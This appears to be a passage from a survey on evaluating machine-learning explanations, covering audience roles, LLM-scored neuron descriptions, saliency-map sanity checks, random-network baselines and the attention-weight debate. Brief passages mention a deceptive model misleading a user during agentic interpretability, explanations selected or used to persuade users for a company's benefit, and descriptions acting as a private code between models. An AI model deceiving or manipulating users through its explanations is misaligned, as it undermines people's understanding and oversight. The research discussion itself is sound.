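| 8 | User | Do something, such as buy a recommended product |

Weller thought that the first six types broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful. Types 7 and 8 are addressed to the user but benefit the company that deploys the system. The same explanation can serve either party. For example, a bank that tells a borrower "we refused you because of your debt" may help the borrower challenge the decision, or may just discourage a complaint.

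Weller cited a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues to show how easily an explanation can soothe people. Researchers asked to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier to make a few copies. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them, compared with 94% when they said "because I'm in a rush" and 93% when they said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The favour was small, and people may examine reasons more carefully when they have more to lose, but the result is still a good argument against judging explanations by how satisfied people are with them. Forward simulation would expose an empty explanation, because the explanation wouldn't help anyone predict the model's output.

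True explanations can mislead too. Weller pointed out that a company may have many to choose from and can pick the one that serves it best.

Weller also showed that giving everyone accurate information can leave everyone worse off. In an example from the study of traffic, six cars cross a road network with two routes, and each journey takes 83 minutes. The drivers then learn of a link road between the routes. Each driver takes whichever route is quickest, but too many use the same stretches, so every journey takes 92 minutes.

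### Six roles

A year later in Stockholm, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sorted audiences by their role in relation to a system. They distinguished explanations of particular outputs from transparency, which for them covered the training data as well as the model's workings. This is how the roles apply to a loan application:

| Role | Who has it | What they need |
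|---|---|---|
| Creator | The system's developers and owners | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Staff who deal with applicants | Explanations, and transparency if it helps them use the system well |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how to use the outputs | Explanations |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Explanations, and sometimes transparency |
| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | Transparency |
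| Examiner | The financial regulator | Explanations and transparency |

The scheme is most helpful for people whom other definitions overlook. A past borrower never sees the model's outputs and has no use for explanations of them, but may want to know what happens if the bank deletes their record. The deletion would immediately change a model that compares applicants with stored cases, while a neural network would stay the same until the bank retrained it. For an examiner, an explanation produced during an investigation should match the one the applicant got at the time.

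People in different roles can also have conflicting goals. The applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender worries that applicants will use this knowledge to game the system. Sometimes it isn't clear who fills a given role. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor, who interprets the system's advice, or the patient, who makes the final choice of treatment.

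*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticised such schemes for being too coarse, treating roles as fixed, and confusing what people know with what they need. An auditor with little technical training might want the same detailed view of individual cases as a developer does.

A recent survey partly supports this criticism. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. And 76% of builders, but only 32% of users, had heard of model cards, the documents in which developers often publish information about a model.

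Users' needs also changed with the situation. For an everyday question, 12% of users put a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a health question. So someone's role is a reasonable first guess at what they need, but a designer also has to know what they are trying to do.

### Language models as the audience

Tomsett and colleagues expected people to fill most of the roles at first, but thought that machines might increasingly take them over. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used one language model both to write explanations and to test them. They wanted a description of each of the 307,200 neurons, or units, in GPT-2 XL, far too many for people to study by hand. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the procedure, which has three steps:

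1. GPT-4 receives five excerpts of text on which the neuron activated strongly. Each is 64 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word, and comes with the neuron's activations. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4, now given only the description, predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

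Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". For the four tokens of "In 2000 and 2001", the real activations might be 0, 3, 0 and 0, while the activations predicted from the description might be 0, 10, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.58. If the text were "In 2000 and after", the predictions would be 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation would be 1, even though the description still wrongly includes 2001.

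This is forward simulation with GPT-4 in place of a person and a neuron in place of a whole model. It also fits Dhurandhar and colleagues' teacher-student picture, but it avoids the answer-key problem because GPT-4 has to predict the neuron's activations rather than the truth about the world.

In OpenAI's post of the same title, the researchers reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. They found over 1,000 neurons with descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but called most of those neurons "not very interesting." The average score in one layer was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*.

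Atkinson and Feucht also describe two checks by Bills and colleagues. The first replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. This took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. The second addressed a risk specific to machine audiences, that a description might work as a code between two language models but mean nothing to a person. It confirmed that people also preferred the descriptions with high scores.

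Even high-scoring descriptions were often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons activated. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between prompts, such as sentences about different years, and found no evidence that the neurons influenced the output as their descriptions implied.

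The neuron for "2000" shows how a wrong description can score well. The test used five excerpts with strong activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in 1% of all excerpts, there is only about a 5% chance that a random one in the test will contain it and reveal the mistake.

### How reliable the scores are

Researchers have since applied the same approach to features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features. They have also added simpler tests. In *detection*, a language model judges whether a feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens fit the feature's description.

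*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores depend on the test's set-up. For one small language model, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Redrawing the excerpts produced a new set of ten highest-scoring features that overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the descriptions made little difference to simulation scores, so the scores do respond to meaning. Averages over many features were also fairly steady, which makes them more reliable than a list of the "most interpretable" features.

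Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well someone could score without using the descriptions. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such tests, most excerpts in which a feature was active had the feature's strongest activation in the middle. The rule "say yes if the middle token is marked" scored 0.979 on fuzzing tests for 500 features, where guessing would score 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. A rule that only counted marks depended less on the reconstruction and still scored 0.969.

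Chen also examined OpenAI's original data for 400 neurons. The files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so its score can't come from this trick, but the score is clearly unimpressive.

The descriptions still have some value, however. On new excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen also did not find that the flaws changed which features ranked highest, although that test covered only 49 features. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best rule that ignores the descriptions. This standard seems easy to adopt, and necessary because other researchers have found that features from random networks can also score well.

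Researchers still use automated scores to measure interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a detection-style accuracy of 0.866 for neurons in a sparse network and 0.565 for those in an ordinary one. It describes such scores as closely aligned with human judgement. Both networks went through the same test, so the test's set-up probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Language models can now also choose their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system from Claude Opus 4.1 that explained the parts of six circuits, and another language model compared its explanations with published human ones. The system did fairly well, but the human explanations were a poor standard. One component that researchers had named for attending to the previous token attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. Claude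 also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, so agreement with people could mean that the system had repeated their work, including their mistakes.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent models for tabular data that other language models could understand. They tested this by giving GPT-4o only a printed description of a trained model, such as its formula, and asking what the model would predict. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression, 17% for the most accurate black box, and 71% for one of the new models, which predicted nearly as well as the black box. AI systems that analysed data with the new models scored 8% to 73% higher on a benchmark. Only language models took the reading tests, so people might find the descriptions much harder to follow.

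### Agentic interpretability

Been Kim has proposed almost the reverse arrangement, with the language model as the teacher and a person as the student. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, define a method as agentic if the model actively helps someone understand it over a conversation. The model infers what the user knows and uses that to improve the user's understanding of the model. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which open the black box.

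For example, a model that had discovered a new chess concept could give a player examples, set puzzles and work out what the player had misunderstood. To test the lesson, researchers would show the player new positions, ask whether the concept applied, and compare the answers with the model's. This is close to forward simulation, though the player has to predict only one of the model's judgements. If the model's answers were unavailable, researchers could check whether the player won more games.

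The paper offers hypothetical examples rather than experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not know why it behaves as it does, and that a deceptive one could mislead its student. They therefore think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's activations while asking it to explain the effects. A model that gave false explanations would then have to keep them consistent with what the researchers could see.

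Interactive explanations are harder to evaluate than fixed ones because the user's replies shape what the model explains next, so each user gets a somewhat different explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development, while keeping tests with people as the eventual goal. But a language model might understand a hint that no person would.

Weller's distinction between audience and beneficiary also applies to a model that keeps track of what a user believes. The model could use that information to teach the user or to persuade them, and the company that supplies the model may profit from persuasion. Forward simulation, which tests whether users can predict the model's output, would again be a better check than asking them whether they felt they understood.

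## The 2018 saliency-map tests: explanations that look right and ignore the model

Most people judge a saliency map by eye. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the bright pixels lie on the dog, the map looks right. In 2018, researchers at Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley, found that some popular methods produce almost the same map after the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Other researchers disputed what this test proves, and later researchers applied it to mechanistic interpretability.

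### Looking where people look

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), presented at the New York workshop, tested whether neural networks' attention falls on the same parts of a picture that people look at. Each network received a photograph and a question about it, such as "What type is the surface?", and used an attention mechanism to weight each region of the photograph when computing the answer.

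To find out where people look, the researchers showed online workers blurred photographs and asked them to sharpen only the parts needed to answer a question. Another group then answered the question using the partly sharpened photographs. In the best version of the task, this second group was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals, so the workers had sharpened nearly everything needed to answer.

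Das and colleagues then divided each map into a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the cells by importance and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Map compared with a person's map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.62 |
| Prediction of where people look when they have no question to answer | 0.50 |
| An artificial map centred on the middle of the picture | 0.46 |
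| The best question-answering network | 0.26 |
| A random map | 0.00 |

The researchers concluded that the networks did not seem to attend to the same parts of a picture as people do. People often look at the middle of a picture, so they repeated the comparison using only human maps that didn't favour the middle. The best network then scored 0.11, and the prediction made without the question scored −0.06.

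This comparison is a reasonable way to learn whether a network looks where its designers would like, but a poor way to judge whether an explanation is faithful. The artificial map contains no information about the question, the photograph or any network, yet it agreed with people better than the networks did. Agreement can also be a bad sign. A map that marked the animal for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have matched what people look at but misrepresented the model. Weller's photocopier example, from the following year's workshop, makes a similar point about verbal explanations, since people accepted a reason that explained nothing.

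### Tiny changes to the input

Another standard needs no human judges. At the Stockholm workshop, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measured the worst violation near an input x:

L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Here f(x) is the list of importance scores a method gives for x, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. A large L means that a small step in the input can change the explanation a lot.

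The two-unit loan network from earlier shows how large L can get. Suppose two borrowers each have an income of 6, with debts of 1.49 and 1.51. Their scores are nearly the same, 3.02 and 2.95, but the gradient is (1, −2) at the lower debt and (1.75, −5) at the higher, because the second unit becomes active when the debt passes 1.5. The gradients are 3.09 apart and the borrowers only 0.02 apart, so the ratio is about 155. Moving both debts closer to 1.5 would make the ratio larger.

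Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods, including LIME, SHAP and plain gradients. For one photograph of a dog, they searched for the small alteration that would change the saliency map the most. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, and the network's probability for "bull mastiff" only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. But the saliency map was very different. Methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than those based on gradients.

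Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also questioned whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. In the loan example, both gradients are correct, and a smoother explanation would hide a real change in how the network treats debt. They thought it depended on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence, including the erratic ones, while someone using the model to learn about the world needs the stable ones.

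A stable explanation may also be unrelated to the model. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a method that explains every case the same way.

### Replacing the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for that connection directly. The researchers, who included Been Kim, reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a network if it stays the same when the network changes. Their main methods, with the results in brief, were:

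| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the score for a class changes with each pixel | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially in the label test |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Mixed |
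| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the activations in the last layer that keeps track of position | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values at each unit on the way back to the image | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map | Failed |

In the first of two tests, the researchers randomised a network's weights. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the image, one layer or block at a time, until they had replaced all the learned weights. At each stage they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original. They also tried randomising only a single layer, with much the same results.

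To measure similarity, they calculated the rank correlation between the two maps' pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once without. They also used SSIM, which compares the patterns of light and dark in small patches, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps did not change, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a viewer could still make out a bird after many layers had been randomised. The correlation between the original and new maps reflected that resemblance when signs were ignored, but it fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included.

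In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on the shuffled data. The network could do this only by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They compared the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, it never revealed anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

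The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop also changed this time, but it still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Gradient × input and integrated gradients changed mainly in sign, and the digit stayed clearly visible. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake such maps for legitimate ones.

### Why the maps look like drawings

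Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird's shape.

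The resemblance comes partly from the architecture of image networks. The researchers analysed a very simple one, which slides a filter of nine weights across the image. At each position a unit outputs the filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds up all the outputs. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an even patch of sky, the units are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient, which makes the outline appear even if the filter's weights are random.

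For gradient × input there is a simpler reason, which a linear model with two pixels is enough to show. Suppose one pixel belongs to a bright pen stroke and has the value 0.9, and the other is dark background with the value 0.05. The weights here are invented:

| | Bright pixel (0.9) | Dark pixel (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, trained weights | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Gradient × input, trained weights | 0.36 | −0.04 |
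| Gradient, random weights | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gradient × input, random weights | −0.63 | 0.015 |

In a linear model, the gradient is the weights. Replacing the trained weights with the random ones moves the larger gradient from the dark pixel to the bright pixel, so a gradient map would change noticeably. But gradient × input gives the bright pixel the larger score with both sets of weights. Only the signs and sizes of the scores change, and a map of absolute values hides the signs.

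The dark pixel gets the larger score only if its weight is more than 18 times the size of the other pixel's weight. If both weights are random draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, that happens about 3.5% of the time. If the background is completely black, with a value of zero, it never happens. For any linear model, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers as gradient × input, so it also tends to give brighter pixels larger scores.

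This may not be a fault. In a linear model, gradient × input is exactly what each pixel contributes to the score. With the trained weights, the contributions add up to the score, 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. A black pixel contributes nothing, whatever the weights are. The map is accurate, but its shape comes from the image, so a viewer who reads the shape as something the network learned will be mistaken.

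Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made a similar objection. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly showed the method passes the weight test if researchers keep the signs of its scores. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves reported that the signs change, so the dispute is mostly about whether to judge the method by its numbers or by the pictures people look at.

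### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that the choice of images had made Guided Backprop look worse than it is. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map for a trained network should mark it, and a map for a random network may mark it too. The maps would then be similar even if the method were sensitive to the model. Photographs with one large object in the centre could cause the same problem.

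They therefore designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of classes.

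Guided Backprop passed in each case. In the third task, its map for the trained network marked the espresso, while its map for a random network marked both photographs. Plain gradients also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other.

Their evidence is a set of example maps that they compared by eye. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against this, although here the researchers knew which object mattered. The examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model altogether. But someone with a photograph of a single bird still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything about birds.

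### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues started from two kinds of test that ranked saliency methods differently. In one, they took 1,000 photographs, blurred the patches each method ranked highest, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, though it had done worse than all three when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

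The first of their two explanations is that noisy maps score well on the weight test. Two unrelated maps of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced new noise for every network would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

Randomising from the output backwards also leaves much of the network intact at first. The early layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and Binder and colleagues proved that large activations are likely to dominate the output even after random weights multiply them. This applies the two-pixel argument to activations inside the network. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes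 stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful saliency map should hardly have changed either.

This second argument doesn't fully justify Guided Backprop's results in the original experiment, because the method's maps stayed the same even when every layer was random and the network had no learned structure left to preserve. The blurring test is also imperfect, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged, because partly blurred photographs are unlike those the network was trained on. Researchers have tried to fix this by retraining the network after removing the marked pixels.

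Binder and colleagues accepted the weight test as a yes-or-no check but not as a way to rank methods, which seems right. Passing shows that something in the map depends on the weights, but not that the map marks the pixels the network used, since random static would pass too. Failing is more informative, provided the task should produce different maps for a trained and a random network.

### Random language models

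Mechanistic researchers have an advantage here because they look at a model's activations instead of highlighting parts of the image. But they also have to judge whether their results mean anything, often by checking whether a feature has an understandable description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether random networks would also seem to have understandable features.

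They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models in Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of them. One was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test on its own descriptions.

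In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that represented each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

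The control suggests that the random models did so well because a random network still turns the same word into the same numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "small" or "tasks", and a description of that feature is easy to write and test. The feature carries information about the text, which the network can pass on without having learned anything.

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random models by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in random models tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. Averaging the scores hides this difference, because an easy description of one word counts as much as a correct description of an abstract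 idea.

The paper first circulated under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title faults the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the system that wrote and scored the descriptions. This is a better defense of autoencoders than of the scores, which many researchers had used as evidence that autoencoders work.

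### Random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment by keeping the language model trained and making part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting directions.

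On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the random versions came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from features' descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of one feature at detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
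| Success at changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the last test, for example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

The baseline in these comparisons is less random than it sounds, because the strong results for reproducing activations, describing features and editing facts come from the soft-frozen version. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point has a cosine of 0.8 with that point, but it can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that reduces the training loss, so it can still learn a lot.

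The stricter versions did worse on most tests. With the decoder or encoder completely frozen, the autoencoder reproduced only 58% or 60% of the variation, respectively, and success at editing facts fell to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as a trained one. An autoencoder with 73,728 features will probably contain one that matches a given concept by chance, so this test is the weakest evidence that training found anything.

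Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but the closely related BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. So the number of features recovered depends heavily on the type of autoencoder, and you can't tell which type has found the right features from how well it reproduces activations. The researchers presented their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

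### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found "active" spots in its brain, because a scan contains a very large number of spots and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing them all. If someone tests 1,000 spots and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass even when there is no brain activity.

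Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argued that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Saliency maps, autoencoders, circuits and other methods have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. They proposed treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against what the same method finds in random networks. If T is any measure of how good an explanation is, and researchers run the method on B random networks, then

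p = (1 + number of random networks with a T at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough for a p below 0.05.

They tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract some piece of information from a network's activations. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, Google's language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. These probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

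These results don't show that BERT's other layers lack the information. Words like "excellent" are good evidence of a positive review, and a random network can pass them on, as Pythia did. The comparison measures how much training added. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The model's representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation before later layers processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance.

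Some researchers would rather judge an explanation by its usefulness, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Méloux and colleagues sympathise but point out that a test of usefulness can mislead in the same way unless it includes a control. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

They also think that comparison with random networks is only a minimum requirement, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In their smallest example, an input is either 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone produces the right output when the other is switched off. "A does it" and "B does it" therefore both pass that test perfectly, and they are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them.

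A different experiment shows that the explanation must include both parts. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which contradicts "B does it." Setting B to 1 instead has the same effect, which contradicts "A does it." In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which experiment will distinguish between rival explanations.

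## What makes an explanation faithful: from attention weights to circuits

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed. Comparisons with random networks can expose a method whose explanations don't depend on the trained weights, as was true of some saliency methods tested in 2018. But an explanation can depend on those weights and still give the wrong reason for a prediction. In 2019, a dispute about attention weights pushed natural language processing researchers to say more precisely what faithfulness requires.

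### Same prediction, different attention

An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to average the network's activations for the words. The network computes its answer from that average, so researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as an explanation.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

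They first compared attention with the gradient and with *leave-one-out* scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. They used a rank correlation, as Das and colleagues had for human attention. Ranges cover the two classes in a dataset:

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
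| Film reviews: good or bad | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Posts: hockey or baseball | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Hospital records: diabetes or not | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts from a story | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries information forward from one word to the next, so its activations for each word also reflect the surrounding words, whereas in the simpler network they depend on that word alone. Attention agreed with the gradient fairly well in the simpler network but only weakly in the LSTM. The gradient is also an imperfect measure of what a model does, but in the LSTMs it agreed with leave-one-out scores better than attention agreed with either.

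To test the second idea, Jain and Wallace took trained networks and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the network had put much of its attention on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Shuffling the weights typically moved the predicted probability of a positive review by only 0.006. The search found weights that favoured "was" and left the probability at 0.01. Jain and Wallace very often found such alternatives across the datasets.

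For example, suppose a review has only two words, "waste" and "was". One word gets a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the network turns the weighted average of their scores into a probability.

| How the network reads words | Score for "waste" | Score for "was" | Probability, attention on "waste" | Probability, attention on "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | −4.8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
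| In context | −4.8 | −4.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the activations for "was" already reflect the negative sentiment of "waste", so it makes little difference which word gets the attention. A reader who saw "was" highlighted would conclude that the network had relied on a meaningless word.

### The reply

Two months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so a search could adjust 179 weights to keep one prediction fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that a serious alternative had to come from a trained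 model whose attention differs from the original model's on every text. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On the two news datasets, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these datasets, since attention can't explain much in a network that does nearly as well without it. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

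They also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. For one class of the diabetes records the weights varied a good deal, which made the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less surprising.

They then trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. For each text, training minimised

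TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the adversary (a) and the original, or base, network (b). TVD measures how far apart the two networks' predictions are, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the training rewards different attention.

The adversaries succeeded in imitating the original model's predictions with different attention. On film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.906, against the original's 0.902. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Still, the trained adversaries lost more accuracy in imitating the predictions than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the search had made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is.

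In its last test, "Attention is not not Explanation" gave the attention weights to a simple network that looked at each word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. The paper took this as evidence that ordinary attention picks out words that matter.

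This shows that the weights contain information about the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. Training had pushed the adversary's attention away from the words the original model weighted heavily, so the adversary's weights were predictably a poor guide for a network that can't use context, even though the adversary itself classified reviews well with them.

The two papers disagree less on the main question than their titles suggest. Both found networks that make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should concern anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction, but that it doesn't count against attention as a *plausible* explanation, one that people find convincing.

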